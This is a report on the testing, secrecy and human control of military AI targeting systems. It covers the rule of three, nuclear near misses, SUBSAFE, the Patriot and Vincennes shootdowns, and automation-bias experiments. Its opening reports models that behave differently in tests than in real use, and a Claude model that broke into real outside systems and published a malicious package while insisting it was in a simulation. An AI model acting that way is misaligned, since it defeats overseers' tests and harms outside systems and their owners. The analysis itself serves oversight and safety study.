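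Some language models and the agents built on them can also tell tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The company's testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings simulated, although separate copies of it, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of that evidence to come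 from real systems.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated that misbehaviour this severe was likely. None of its earlier hacking exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task with no permitted solution. Even with full access to the model, the company's interpretability tools only "weakly" suggested that what Mythos 5 wrote might differ from its internal state. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running.

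Armed forces test planning software in exercises designed to resemble real crises. A model might recommend a reckless move in a real crisis because its input looked like a war game, or it might pass an exercise by behaving more cautiously than it would in a war. Language models also give inconsistent answers in crisis simulations, so testers could find it hard to tell whether a model behaves differently in exercises or its answers are just varying as usual.

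### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can rule out a given *p*, with 95% confidence, once a system that bad would have no more than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is poor for very small numbers of trials, so the first row of the table uses the exact figure, which comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026). The last column applies each rate to 13,500 uses, the reported number of US strikes in Iran.

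| Trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Expected failures in 13,500 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 3,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 135 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1.35 |

The true rate may be much lower than the figure in the second column, but the test cannot show that it is. Bad systems often pass short tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of a clean record on a well-known set of 313 safety questions. Ruling out very rare failures takes impractically many runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs.

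That paper also describes a way to reduce the number of trials. If engineers can prove mathematically that a program is correct on most of its possible inputs, they only have to test the rest. This works well when someone can state exactly what the correct output is. But nobody has an exact definition of what an ambulance looks like through dust, which is why developers use trained models to recognize one.

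The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. Three thousand frames of video from one afternoon over one airfield amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of 60 combinations of terrain, weather and sensor, an army needs 18,000 trials without a failure. The assumption fails altogether against an enemy, who does not choose camouflage at random. Boothby argues that testers must list everything that can make the system perform badly, including hacking and misread instructions, and test for all of it, but opacity makes such a list very hard to complete.

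*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, which is about software agents, adds that testing a system under human review does not measure how it performs without that review. Much the same applies to targeting. If testers have an hour to check each nomination, their results give the *p* of the careful reviewers in the earlier example, and a unit with two minutes per nomination may have a much higher *p*.

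Simulation can supply many more trials, but only of conditions its designers thought to include. Published results may also lack the information needed to interpret them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% could be rounded, and that it means little unless readers know how many trials were run and how the testers chose them.

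Each update to an AI system weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Thirty thousand trials of one version without a failure do not establish the failure rate of the next, unless engineers can show that the change could not have affected the result, which they usually cannot do with an opaque model. Testers can easily rerun the model on stored images, which will catch many new errors. But if developers have used those images to improve the model, a test without errors is weak evidence of how it will perform on new images. Trials with troops and vehicles take far longer to repeat. The Pentagon plans to field new commercial models within 30 days of release. To show in that time that a model's failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need to run 1,000 trials a day without a failure, and they would have to start again with the next release.

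### Is a good track record enough?

People already trust many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Soldiers work with military dogs and with one another without being able to inspect the brains of either. If a good track record is enough in these cases, it is fair to ask why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

Wood argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system. He compares operators to dog handlers, who can often predict a dog's behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows far more about why dogs act as they do. Operators may have no time to read explanations in combat, and nobody can read them when a weapon is operating out of contact. Explanations could even do harm by persuading commanders that anyone can operate the system without getting to know it. In *AI,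 Trust, and Teaming* he adds that if an opaque system keeps working across many test conditions, people have good grounds to call it capable and reliable.

This argument is convincing where the track record is good. Software that predicts which aircraft parts will fail can build such a record quickly, because mechanics inspect the parts and check its predictions, and no opponent is trying to fool it. Drugs have similar advantages because regulators require trials before sale, every tablet contains the same molecule, and doctors report side effects afterwards. The argument may also hold for some combat uses, such as Wood's example of an AI pilot for dogfights between fighter jets, where he sees much less danger of hitting the wrong target.

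Such a record is much harder to build for a targeting system. Often nobody can visit the site of a strike, so a mistaken one may be recorded as a success. Some programmes may not be collecting the data at all. NPR reports that in the GAO's survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after fielding. Even a good record may not predict later performance, because the enemy changes its methods and the next war may be fought in a different landscape. A handler can know one dog for years, but an update can replace a model overnight. Unlike one dog's bad habit, a fault in the new model can appear in every system that runs it on the same day.

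Human soldiers are a closer comparison, since they too are opaque and meet situations for which nobody trained them. Boothby replies that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors, which may be impossible with AI. He probably overstates the difference, because psychologists have found that people can be wrong about why they acted as they did, as Šekrst and Geld note. But commanders have long experience of how fear and exhaustion affect people, and they have no comparable experience with a newly released model.

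The track-record argument is weakest for rare and catastrophic events. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Peacetime use can show how often a warning system raises false alarms, but no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there is no record of how well any system would recognise one.

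## How secrecy hides errors and slows their correction

Armed forces can partly make up for not understanding an AI system by studying how it fails in use, but only if reports of failures reach people who can act on them. Institutional secrecy, the withholding of information through classification, contract or habit, can block those reports. It is the outer layer of what Ashley Deeks, a former National Security Council lawyer, calls the "double black box".

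Secrecy often keeps information from people inside the government too. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), an interview about her book, Deeks gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who is cleared for a case about nuclear secrets but not for a counter-terrorism operation. Security officials call these separate areas of access compartments.

### What each overseer cannot see

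Government lawyers are supposed to check that an operation is legal. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt, Deeks argues that these lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a model when government engineers built it, and even more when a contractor did. If an agency collected some of the data without a required warrant, its lawyers may never find out. Officials have misunderstood secret technology even when it didn't involve AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once gave the court that supervises foreign surveillance a wrong account of how the National Security Agency's tools worked.

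Engineers make choices that have legal consequences. Deeks cites an experiment in which 52 programmers, working in three groups, wrote software to detect speeding in the same driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the programmers had to settle questions such as whether three seconds over the limit counted. The law of war is much vaguer than a speed limit. It forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A lawyer who never sees how engineers turned "excessive" into software cannot check their interpretation.

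Members of Congress can question officials and cut off funding, but first they must know there is something to ask about. After a strike on the wrong building, they may hear that the intelligence was faulty without hearing that software proposed the target. Patel adds that they may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report. They could then treat several errors by one model as unrelated mistakes.

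Giving congressional committees more information would solve only part of the problem. Deeks finds that the committees have struggled to understand technically complex programmes even when they had access. Members may also have little desire to scrutinise military AI, since both parties consider it essential to competing with China.

Courts see very few of these cases, and judges usually defer to the government on national security. Someone who wants to sue over a drone strike may not even be able to find out whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. Guariglia (2026) told a hearing in June that plaintiffs cannot see the training data or decision processes of national security AI. The surveillance court is a partial exception, though it does not review military strikes. Its judges work with classified material and could ask how an AI tool reached its conclusion.

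Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, can read classified records. But the Inspector General Act lets the Secretary of Defense cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operational or intelligence matters, though the secretary must notify Congress. Even an inspector with every record may learn that an AI model gave a wrong answer but not why. Patel writes that privacy and civil liberties offices, which also provide internal oversight, have lacked access and resources, and that agencies' chief AI officers have to promote AI as well as check it.

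Contractors' trade secrecy adds to the government's own. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies, and the public generally cannot see what their government contracts contain. Companies may also refuse to show the government their data or algorithms, in which case even officials with the highest security clearance cannot examine them. The Pentagon could demand access before it buys, but it has less bargaining power once its units depend on a product.

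Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people are black boxes too and often give false reasons for their actions without realising it. Deeks agreed but said that Congress can summon an official, ask follow-up questions and test one answer against another. This is an advantage of human decisions, although an official can refuse to answer in public because the matter is classified.

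### From secrecy to accidents

Deeks is mainly concerned with lawful and accountable government, but in her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box* she also argues that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink, even among competent, well-meaning officials. An invented example shows how this could lead to accidents. Suppose an operator notices that software marks ambulances as military trucks when the sun is low. The operator's report stays in one security compartment, while the engineer who would recognise the cause works in another. Nobody warns other units that use the same software. Since nobody outside the programme is asking about the problem, a commander with more urgent work can leave the fault uncorrected.

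Information can stay hidden without anyone concealing it on purpose. *Implementing Change* (Zegart, 2011) describes what sociologists call "structural secrecy": the more specialised an organisation becomes, the harder it is for one part to understand or improve another's work. Classification makes this worse.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack between the parts that trouble in one spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents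 "normal" because they follow from the system's design, however rare they are.

*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) describes how a computer chip failed at the North American air-defence headquarters on 3 June 1980, and the computers there reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The staff needed time to establish that the alarm was false and to trace the fault. If US forces had been set to launch automatically on such a warning, the staff would not have had time to do either.

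High reliability theory, the main rival to Perrow's, holds that organisations can run hazardous technology very safely if they manage it well. Its supporters studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among other cases. They credit these organisations' good safety records to backup equipment and staff, intensive training, leaders who put safety first, and constant learning from errors.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). They point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. The high reliability researchers also watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather. But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too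 pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was adding backups, which makes a system more complex. Engineers can also simplify a system or build in more slack. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents and defines its terms poorly.

Secrecy is a problem under both high reliability theory and Perrow's theory of accidents. High reliability depends on learning from errors, and people cannot learn from errors they never hear about. The accidents Perrow describes often begin where the work of two groups meets, and dividing secret work into compartments deliberately keeps each group from knowing what the others do. Dulac and colleagues describe similar ignorance in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo and timetable did not know how their decisions affected one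 another.

AI targeting systems are often complex in Perrow's sense. The Maven Smart System, for example, can merge data from well over 100 sources, so an old database entry could make a doubtful image label look confirmed. How tightly coupled these systems are depends on the time available. If staff have several days to review a target list, someone may notice the old entry, but this is much less likely if the strike comes minutes after detection.

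### What Sagan found in the US nuclear arsenal

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory on American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This should have been an easy case for high reliability theory, because everyone involved had strong reasons to avoid an accident and the armed forces had money and discipline. But Sagan found a history of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better.

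Several errors happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, as Sagan recounts in his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003). Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and long-range missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth in a previously scheduled test. Nobody responsible seems to have considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack. On 28 October, the air-defence headquarters received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a training tape, and officers realised this only after no explosion occurred in Tampa.

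During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside authorisation, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators later examined the breach, someone altered the evidence to hide it from higher authorities. The commands did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and they repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in 1973.

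Sagan argues that blame causes much of this failure to learn. Senior officers have an incentive to fault junior operators, because doing so protects the officers and replacing one person costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can. Classification makes outsiders less likely to discover what the operators left out, although it does not create these incentives.

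Secrecy also kept information from people who were trying to make nuclear weapons safer. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser used a declassified document that listed at least 1,200 nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a former missile officer's review of the book, notes that safety engineers and the crews who handled the weapons often lacked information they needed to make them less dangerous. This is some of the strongest evidence for the critics' premise about secrecy.

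Secrecy did not cause every failure in this history. In the 1970s, weapons scientists at Sandia National Laboratory knew about serious risks in existing warheads and proposed extra safety devices, but they could not overcome the Air Force's resistance. According to Borrie, the Air Force wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command planned to move its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, pointed this out. The command's officers resisted, partly for fear of embarrassment before Congress, so the analysts took their case to the leaders of the Air Force, who changed the plan. The analysts succeeded without a public debate because they did not answer to the command and could appeal to its superiors.

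No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, despite decades of opportunity, and supporters of high reliability theory can cite this record. Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, where arriving safely does not show that the ice was thick. Both views fit the absence of a disaster, so the near misses are more informative. Sagan found many of them only by searching through records the military had kept secret.

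### How aviation investigators share what they learn

Civil aviation works very differently. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil flight, investigators examine accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. The investigating state is supposed to publish a final report, within a year if possible, so an airline in Brazil can learn from a crash in Japan. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting mistakes and near misses since 1976. It removes names before sharing the reports, and pilots who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

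Aviation investigators still keep some evidence private. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. The board's conclusions about the cause of a crash are also inadmissible in lawsuits for damages. These rules protect the people who provide evidence while keeping the findings public.

After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually holds two inquiries. A safety board promises witnesses that the service will use their statements only to prevent accidents. Those statements and the board's own analysis are privileged, so outsiders cannot normally obtain them. A separate accident board gathers evidence again and writes a public report. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements from a safety inquiry. Under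 this arrangement, a pilot may admit to a mistake that would stay hidden in an open hearing, so this kind of secrecy can help correct errors. But outsiders cannot check whether the privileged analysis reached a different conclusion from the public report, or whether anyone acted on it.

Published findings do not always prevent the next accident. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, investigators soon drew attention to flight-control software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. US regulators let the aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people. Plane crashes are also obvious, whereas a military can record a wrongful strike as a success. No reporting rule can remove this difference, because an unrecognised error leads to no inquiry whose findings could be published.

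### The submarine counterexample

The US Navy's submarine programmes are the hardest case to reconcile with the view that safety requires openness. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the probable sequence. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice then probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

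The Navy had received a warning. During the *Thresher*'s last shipyard stay, workers used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14% of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. EB Landing's *Lessons From the Loss of USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2026) lists schedule pressure, poor quality assurance and overconfidence in existing methods among the inquiry's findings.

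Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme narrowly meant to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost one, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better designs may explain part of the improvement, and the earlier figure includes small, primitive boats from the First World War era, but the difference is too large to be luck.

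The public had little to do with SUBSAFE's daily work, and the Navy kept most of the inquiry's records secret until 2020, when it began releasing them after a retired submarine officer sued. Sullivan's account suggests that SUBSAFE was effective for reasons other than public oversight.

- **Fixed standards.** The requirements are written down and non-negotiable, and they cover the design, materials, construction and testing of every part that keeps a submarine watertight.
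- **Evidence.** Workers sign records of what they did and keep test results for the life of the submarine. Without these records the Navy will not certify the work, however good it is.
- **Authority to stop.** The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a standard. A separate technical authority has to approve any exception, and a submarine cannot go to sea until the certifying official has confirmed that everyone agrees and has resolved any dissent.
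- **Audits.** A third office, independent of the other two, inspects both the submarines and the organisations that build and repair them, including the Navy's own headquarters.

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, is independent in a similar way. A 1982 executive order gives its director duties in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and an eight-year term, longer than the terms of most officials who might want to overrule the office. A summary of Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, describes the programme's record as flawless. The office keeps its reactor designs secret but publishes yearly figures on radiation exposure and radioactive releases.

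These programmes are good evidence that independent oversight can prevent accidents with little help from the public, and that openness without the authority to stop work may achieve less. The Pentagon's current AI strategy instead lets a board whose job is to speed up adoption waive requirements. SUBSAFE also allows exceptions, but the people who approve them are not responsible for the schedule.

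There are two reasons to doubt that a secret SUBSAFE for targeting software would work as well. Inspectors can test a pipe joint against a fixed standard, but nobody has an equally exact standard for recognising a military truck. The Navy can also keep a submarine in port until it is safe, whereas an army at war may feel unable to wait until its software is safe.

The most important difference is that a lost submarine kills the Navy's own people, while a wrongful strike usually kills foreigners, who have no vote and no seat on any safety board. Sullivan told Congress that submarine designers and senior managers also routinely go aboard for sea trials, so the Navy has strong reason to find out why a submarine failed. An armed force has less reason of its own to look for the error behind a wrongful strike, and public pressure is one of the few things that can make up for this. That pressure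 matters less for accidents that mainly endanger the force itself, such as an autonomous weapon firing on its own side.

Public attention also played some part in the submarine case. The Navy could not have hidden 129 deaths, and it testified about the *Thresher* before a congressional committee in 1963 and 1964. By the mid-1980s the programme had grown complacent, and reviewers found that people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy was already looking into the problem, but the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which millions saw on television, added impetus. An independent office can also lose its staff or powers if nobody outside notices. In 2025 Patel described sweeping cuts to the staff who oversee national security agencies.

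### What an enemy could learn

Some secrecy protects soldiers and civilians. Deeks accepts that governments have to hide sensitive tools from adversaries, and that this inevitably means hiding them from the public too. The danger of disclosure is especially clear with image recognition. An enemy who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to a vehicle's appearance would best mislead the model. An enemy without the weights has to build a substitute model or test disguises in the field, where a failed attempt can be fatal. If an army announced that its software often misses trucks under wet netting, the enemy would use wet netting to hide its trucks. Enemies could also paint military markings on civilian vehicles to provoke a wrongful strike.

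But most of what the public would need to judge a programme is not of this kind.

| Information | What an enemy could do with it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on testing and on who approves a strike | Little, unless they give exact thresholds for civilian harm, which an enemy could exploit by hiding among civilians | The public, without the thresholds |
| Yearly totals of AI-assisted strikes and confirmed errors | Use them in propaganda | The public, after a delay if necessary |
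| An inquiry's findings on what went wrong and what has changed | Little, once the fault is fixed | The public, without technical details |
| Error rates by weather, terrain or type of camouflage | Choose the conditions in which the system fails | Testers, auditors and legislators with clearances |
| Weights, training images and sensor settings | Work out disguises in advance | A few specialists with clearances, including some from outside the programme |

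Inquiry findings are probably the most useful of these to publish. The finding that a target record was out of date, for example, would not help an enemy fool a sensor, yet the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike. Publishing error totals is less straightforward because a high figure could embarrass a government or worry its allies. A low figure could mean that nobody looked for errors, so a total is useful only if the armed force also explains how it searched.

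Governments have published similar material before. Patel notes that Congress required officials to review important surveillance court opinions for release, and that even with parts blacked out, these opinions showed the public how some secret programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. Officials can also exaggerate the danger of disclosure. According to Blair, in 2013 the government published a statement of US nuclear targeting requirements that it had treated as top secret only weeks earlier.

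The information in the last two rows of the table should stay out of public view, but independent overseers with clearances could still examine it. Every additional reader could leak it or become a target for spies, but if overseers can't see it, an enemy may find a weakness before the owner does. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages through an undersea cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, believing that American spies could not reach it. According to Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, someone had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there because of the cable. The crew of an American submarine found and tapped the cable, and the Soviet military kept using it until an American spying for Moscow revealed the tap.

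## What it takes for a human to control an AI-assisted weapon

Auditors and legislators examine AI systems before or after they are used. When a strike is minutes away, only the people who operate the weapon or approve the target can stop a mistake. Human control means these people can understand, judge and stop a particular use of force. A person without that ability can still give formal approval, which is much easier to arrange than actual control.

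### What the formulas require

Military writers distinguish three positions for the human. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. These terms describe the person's place in the process, not what the person knows. Someone on the loop with good information and ten minutes to object may have more control than someone in the loop who approves every target after a glance.

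The phrase "meaningful human control", common in international debates, sets a standard for the quality of control. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), it arose from concern about weapons that could roam a wide area for long periods without supervision. The paper defines it broadly as an operator's direct oversight of a system and ability to intervene. It prefers "meaningful human command" because the older phrase neglects the chain of decisions that leads to a weapon's use. The criticism is fair for a weapon like Harpy, since the commander who chooses where and when to launch it has a good deal of control over what it can hit. But if control is spread along a chain of command, each person in it can more easily assume that someone else checked the target.

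The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgment well before an attack, and what is "appropriate" varies with the weapon, so the directive's phrase does not require a person to approve each engagement. This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to respond, but it also leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment is enough.

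None of these formulas addresses the supplier's influence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that an army can keep a human nominally in the loop while an outside company effectively decides which options that person sees. For example, a supplier's update that changes how the software ranks targets could change which ones a tired reviewer reaches first.

### Five conditions for real control

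To stop a wrongful strike, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong and then act on it. The reviewer needs information, time to examine it and the competence to interpret it. Some of the evidence must come from outside the machine, because otherwise the reviewer can only compare the machine's output with itself. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, a person can still approve the strike, as the following invented cases show.

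| Missing condition | How approval can still happen |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows a box labelled "launcher" but not the age of the picture |
| Time | The reviewer has 20 seconds, enough to read the label but not to question it |
| Competence | The reviewer knows which buttons to press but not when the software tends to fail |
| Authority to refuse | The reviewer must justify every refusal to an impatient commander, but never has to justify an approval |
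| Independent evidence | The reviewer checks the address in the same outdated database that the software used |

### How much time reviewers have

The average time available for each target is

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each works per day ÷ targets per day.

Two of these quantities have public figures, though from different places. About 20 people ran the targeting cell in the US Army's Maven exercises, and the European general quoted by RUSI wants to identify 3,000 targets per day. If all 20 people worked 12 hours a day and did nothing but review targets, which is a generous assumption, they would have 14,400 minutes a day between them. The last column of the table assumes that one military lawyer, also on a 12-hour shift, has to see every target.

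| Targets per day | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, one lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 3,000 | 4.8 minutes | 14 seconds |

The checks a reviewer can finish in 4.8 minutes depend on the target. Suppose, again using invented times, that reading a nomination and looking at the picture takes one minute, comparing the picture with an older one takes three, confirming that the database entry is current takes six, and watching the building for civilians takes 50. The reviewer would finish the first two checks but have to skip the other two, which are the most likely to reveal an outdated address or a family. Doing all four checks for 3,000 targets would take 250 people.

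The average time per target can be misleading, because a tank in open desert needs less checking than a house. If 2,700 of the 3,000 targets were easy and took a minute each, the 20 reviewers would have 39 minutes for each of the other 300. Sorting targets this way is probably the best way to handle a shortage of time, but someone has to decide which ones are easy. If the targeting software sorts them by its own confidence scores, reviewers will spend the least time on the mistakes it scored highest.

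Claims about how long operators actually spend reviewing targets are hard to check. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets in Gaza were probably wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The software had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the Army Research Laboratory's study of what went wrong. Of the 11 engagements in which US Patriot units fired, nine were against real missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

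The general who asked for the study was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. Earlier tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. In the Tornado case, the crew also had less than ten seconds to decide.

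The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were some 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. When friendly flights outnumber missiles by this much, even very accurate software can give many false alarms. At a hypothetical rate of one friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile per 10,000 flights, it would have given about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

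Crews also had little independent evidence because the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft worked very badly and batteries had poor links to other radars. The board recommended giving operators more control, but this required new software, displays and training, and proved difficult. Hawley reports that in a later test of upgraded software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still far too common, partly because the crews' training was again inadequate.

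### The *Vincennes* in 1988

The Patriot crews trusted their machine too much, but on the USS *Vincennes* the machine had better information than the people using it. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the ship's Aegis system could not identify types of aircraft, so the common description that it identified Flight 655 as an airliner, which Kahn and colleagues repeat, is wrong. The system did correctly show the aircraft climbing and sending a code of the kind civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send one too.

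The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. An operator picked up a military code and reported an F-14 fighter. His equipment was still set to the area around the airfield, so the signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground. Another sailor then began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his display should have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his own display. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

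Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming may unconsciously distort information to fit that belief. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. The head of US Central Command thought the last false altitude report might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings.

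The machine's design probably contributed. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and the equipment that read identification codes did not automatically follow a moving aircraft. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether computer-assigned track numbers led the crew to confuse two aircraft. According to the inquiry's timeline, the ship first tracked the airliner as 4474 and then as 4131. A few minutes later, 4474 referred to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away.

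The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, looking at the same airliner, correctly judged that it was not a threat. An officer on the *Vincennes* told his captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. A superior also agreed that the *Vincennes* could fire, but the superior's headquarters had no usable live data link and could not check what the ship reported, so the second approval added no new evidence.

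### Experiments on automation bias

People can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Researchers have found both algorithm aversion and automation bias in experiments, and the most recent experiments with military participants show more aversion than many critics expected.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the best-known earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

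People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

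Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to their West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests reviewers can use information about a system's reliability if they have it.

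The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the researchers counted any unchanged answer as a rejection. They appear to have included rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI, since the number of rounds they analysed is close to the total for all easy rounds with AI advice.

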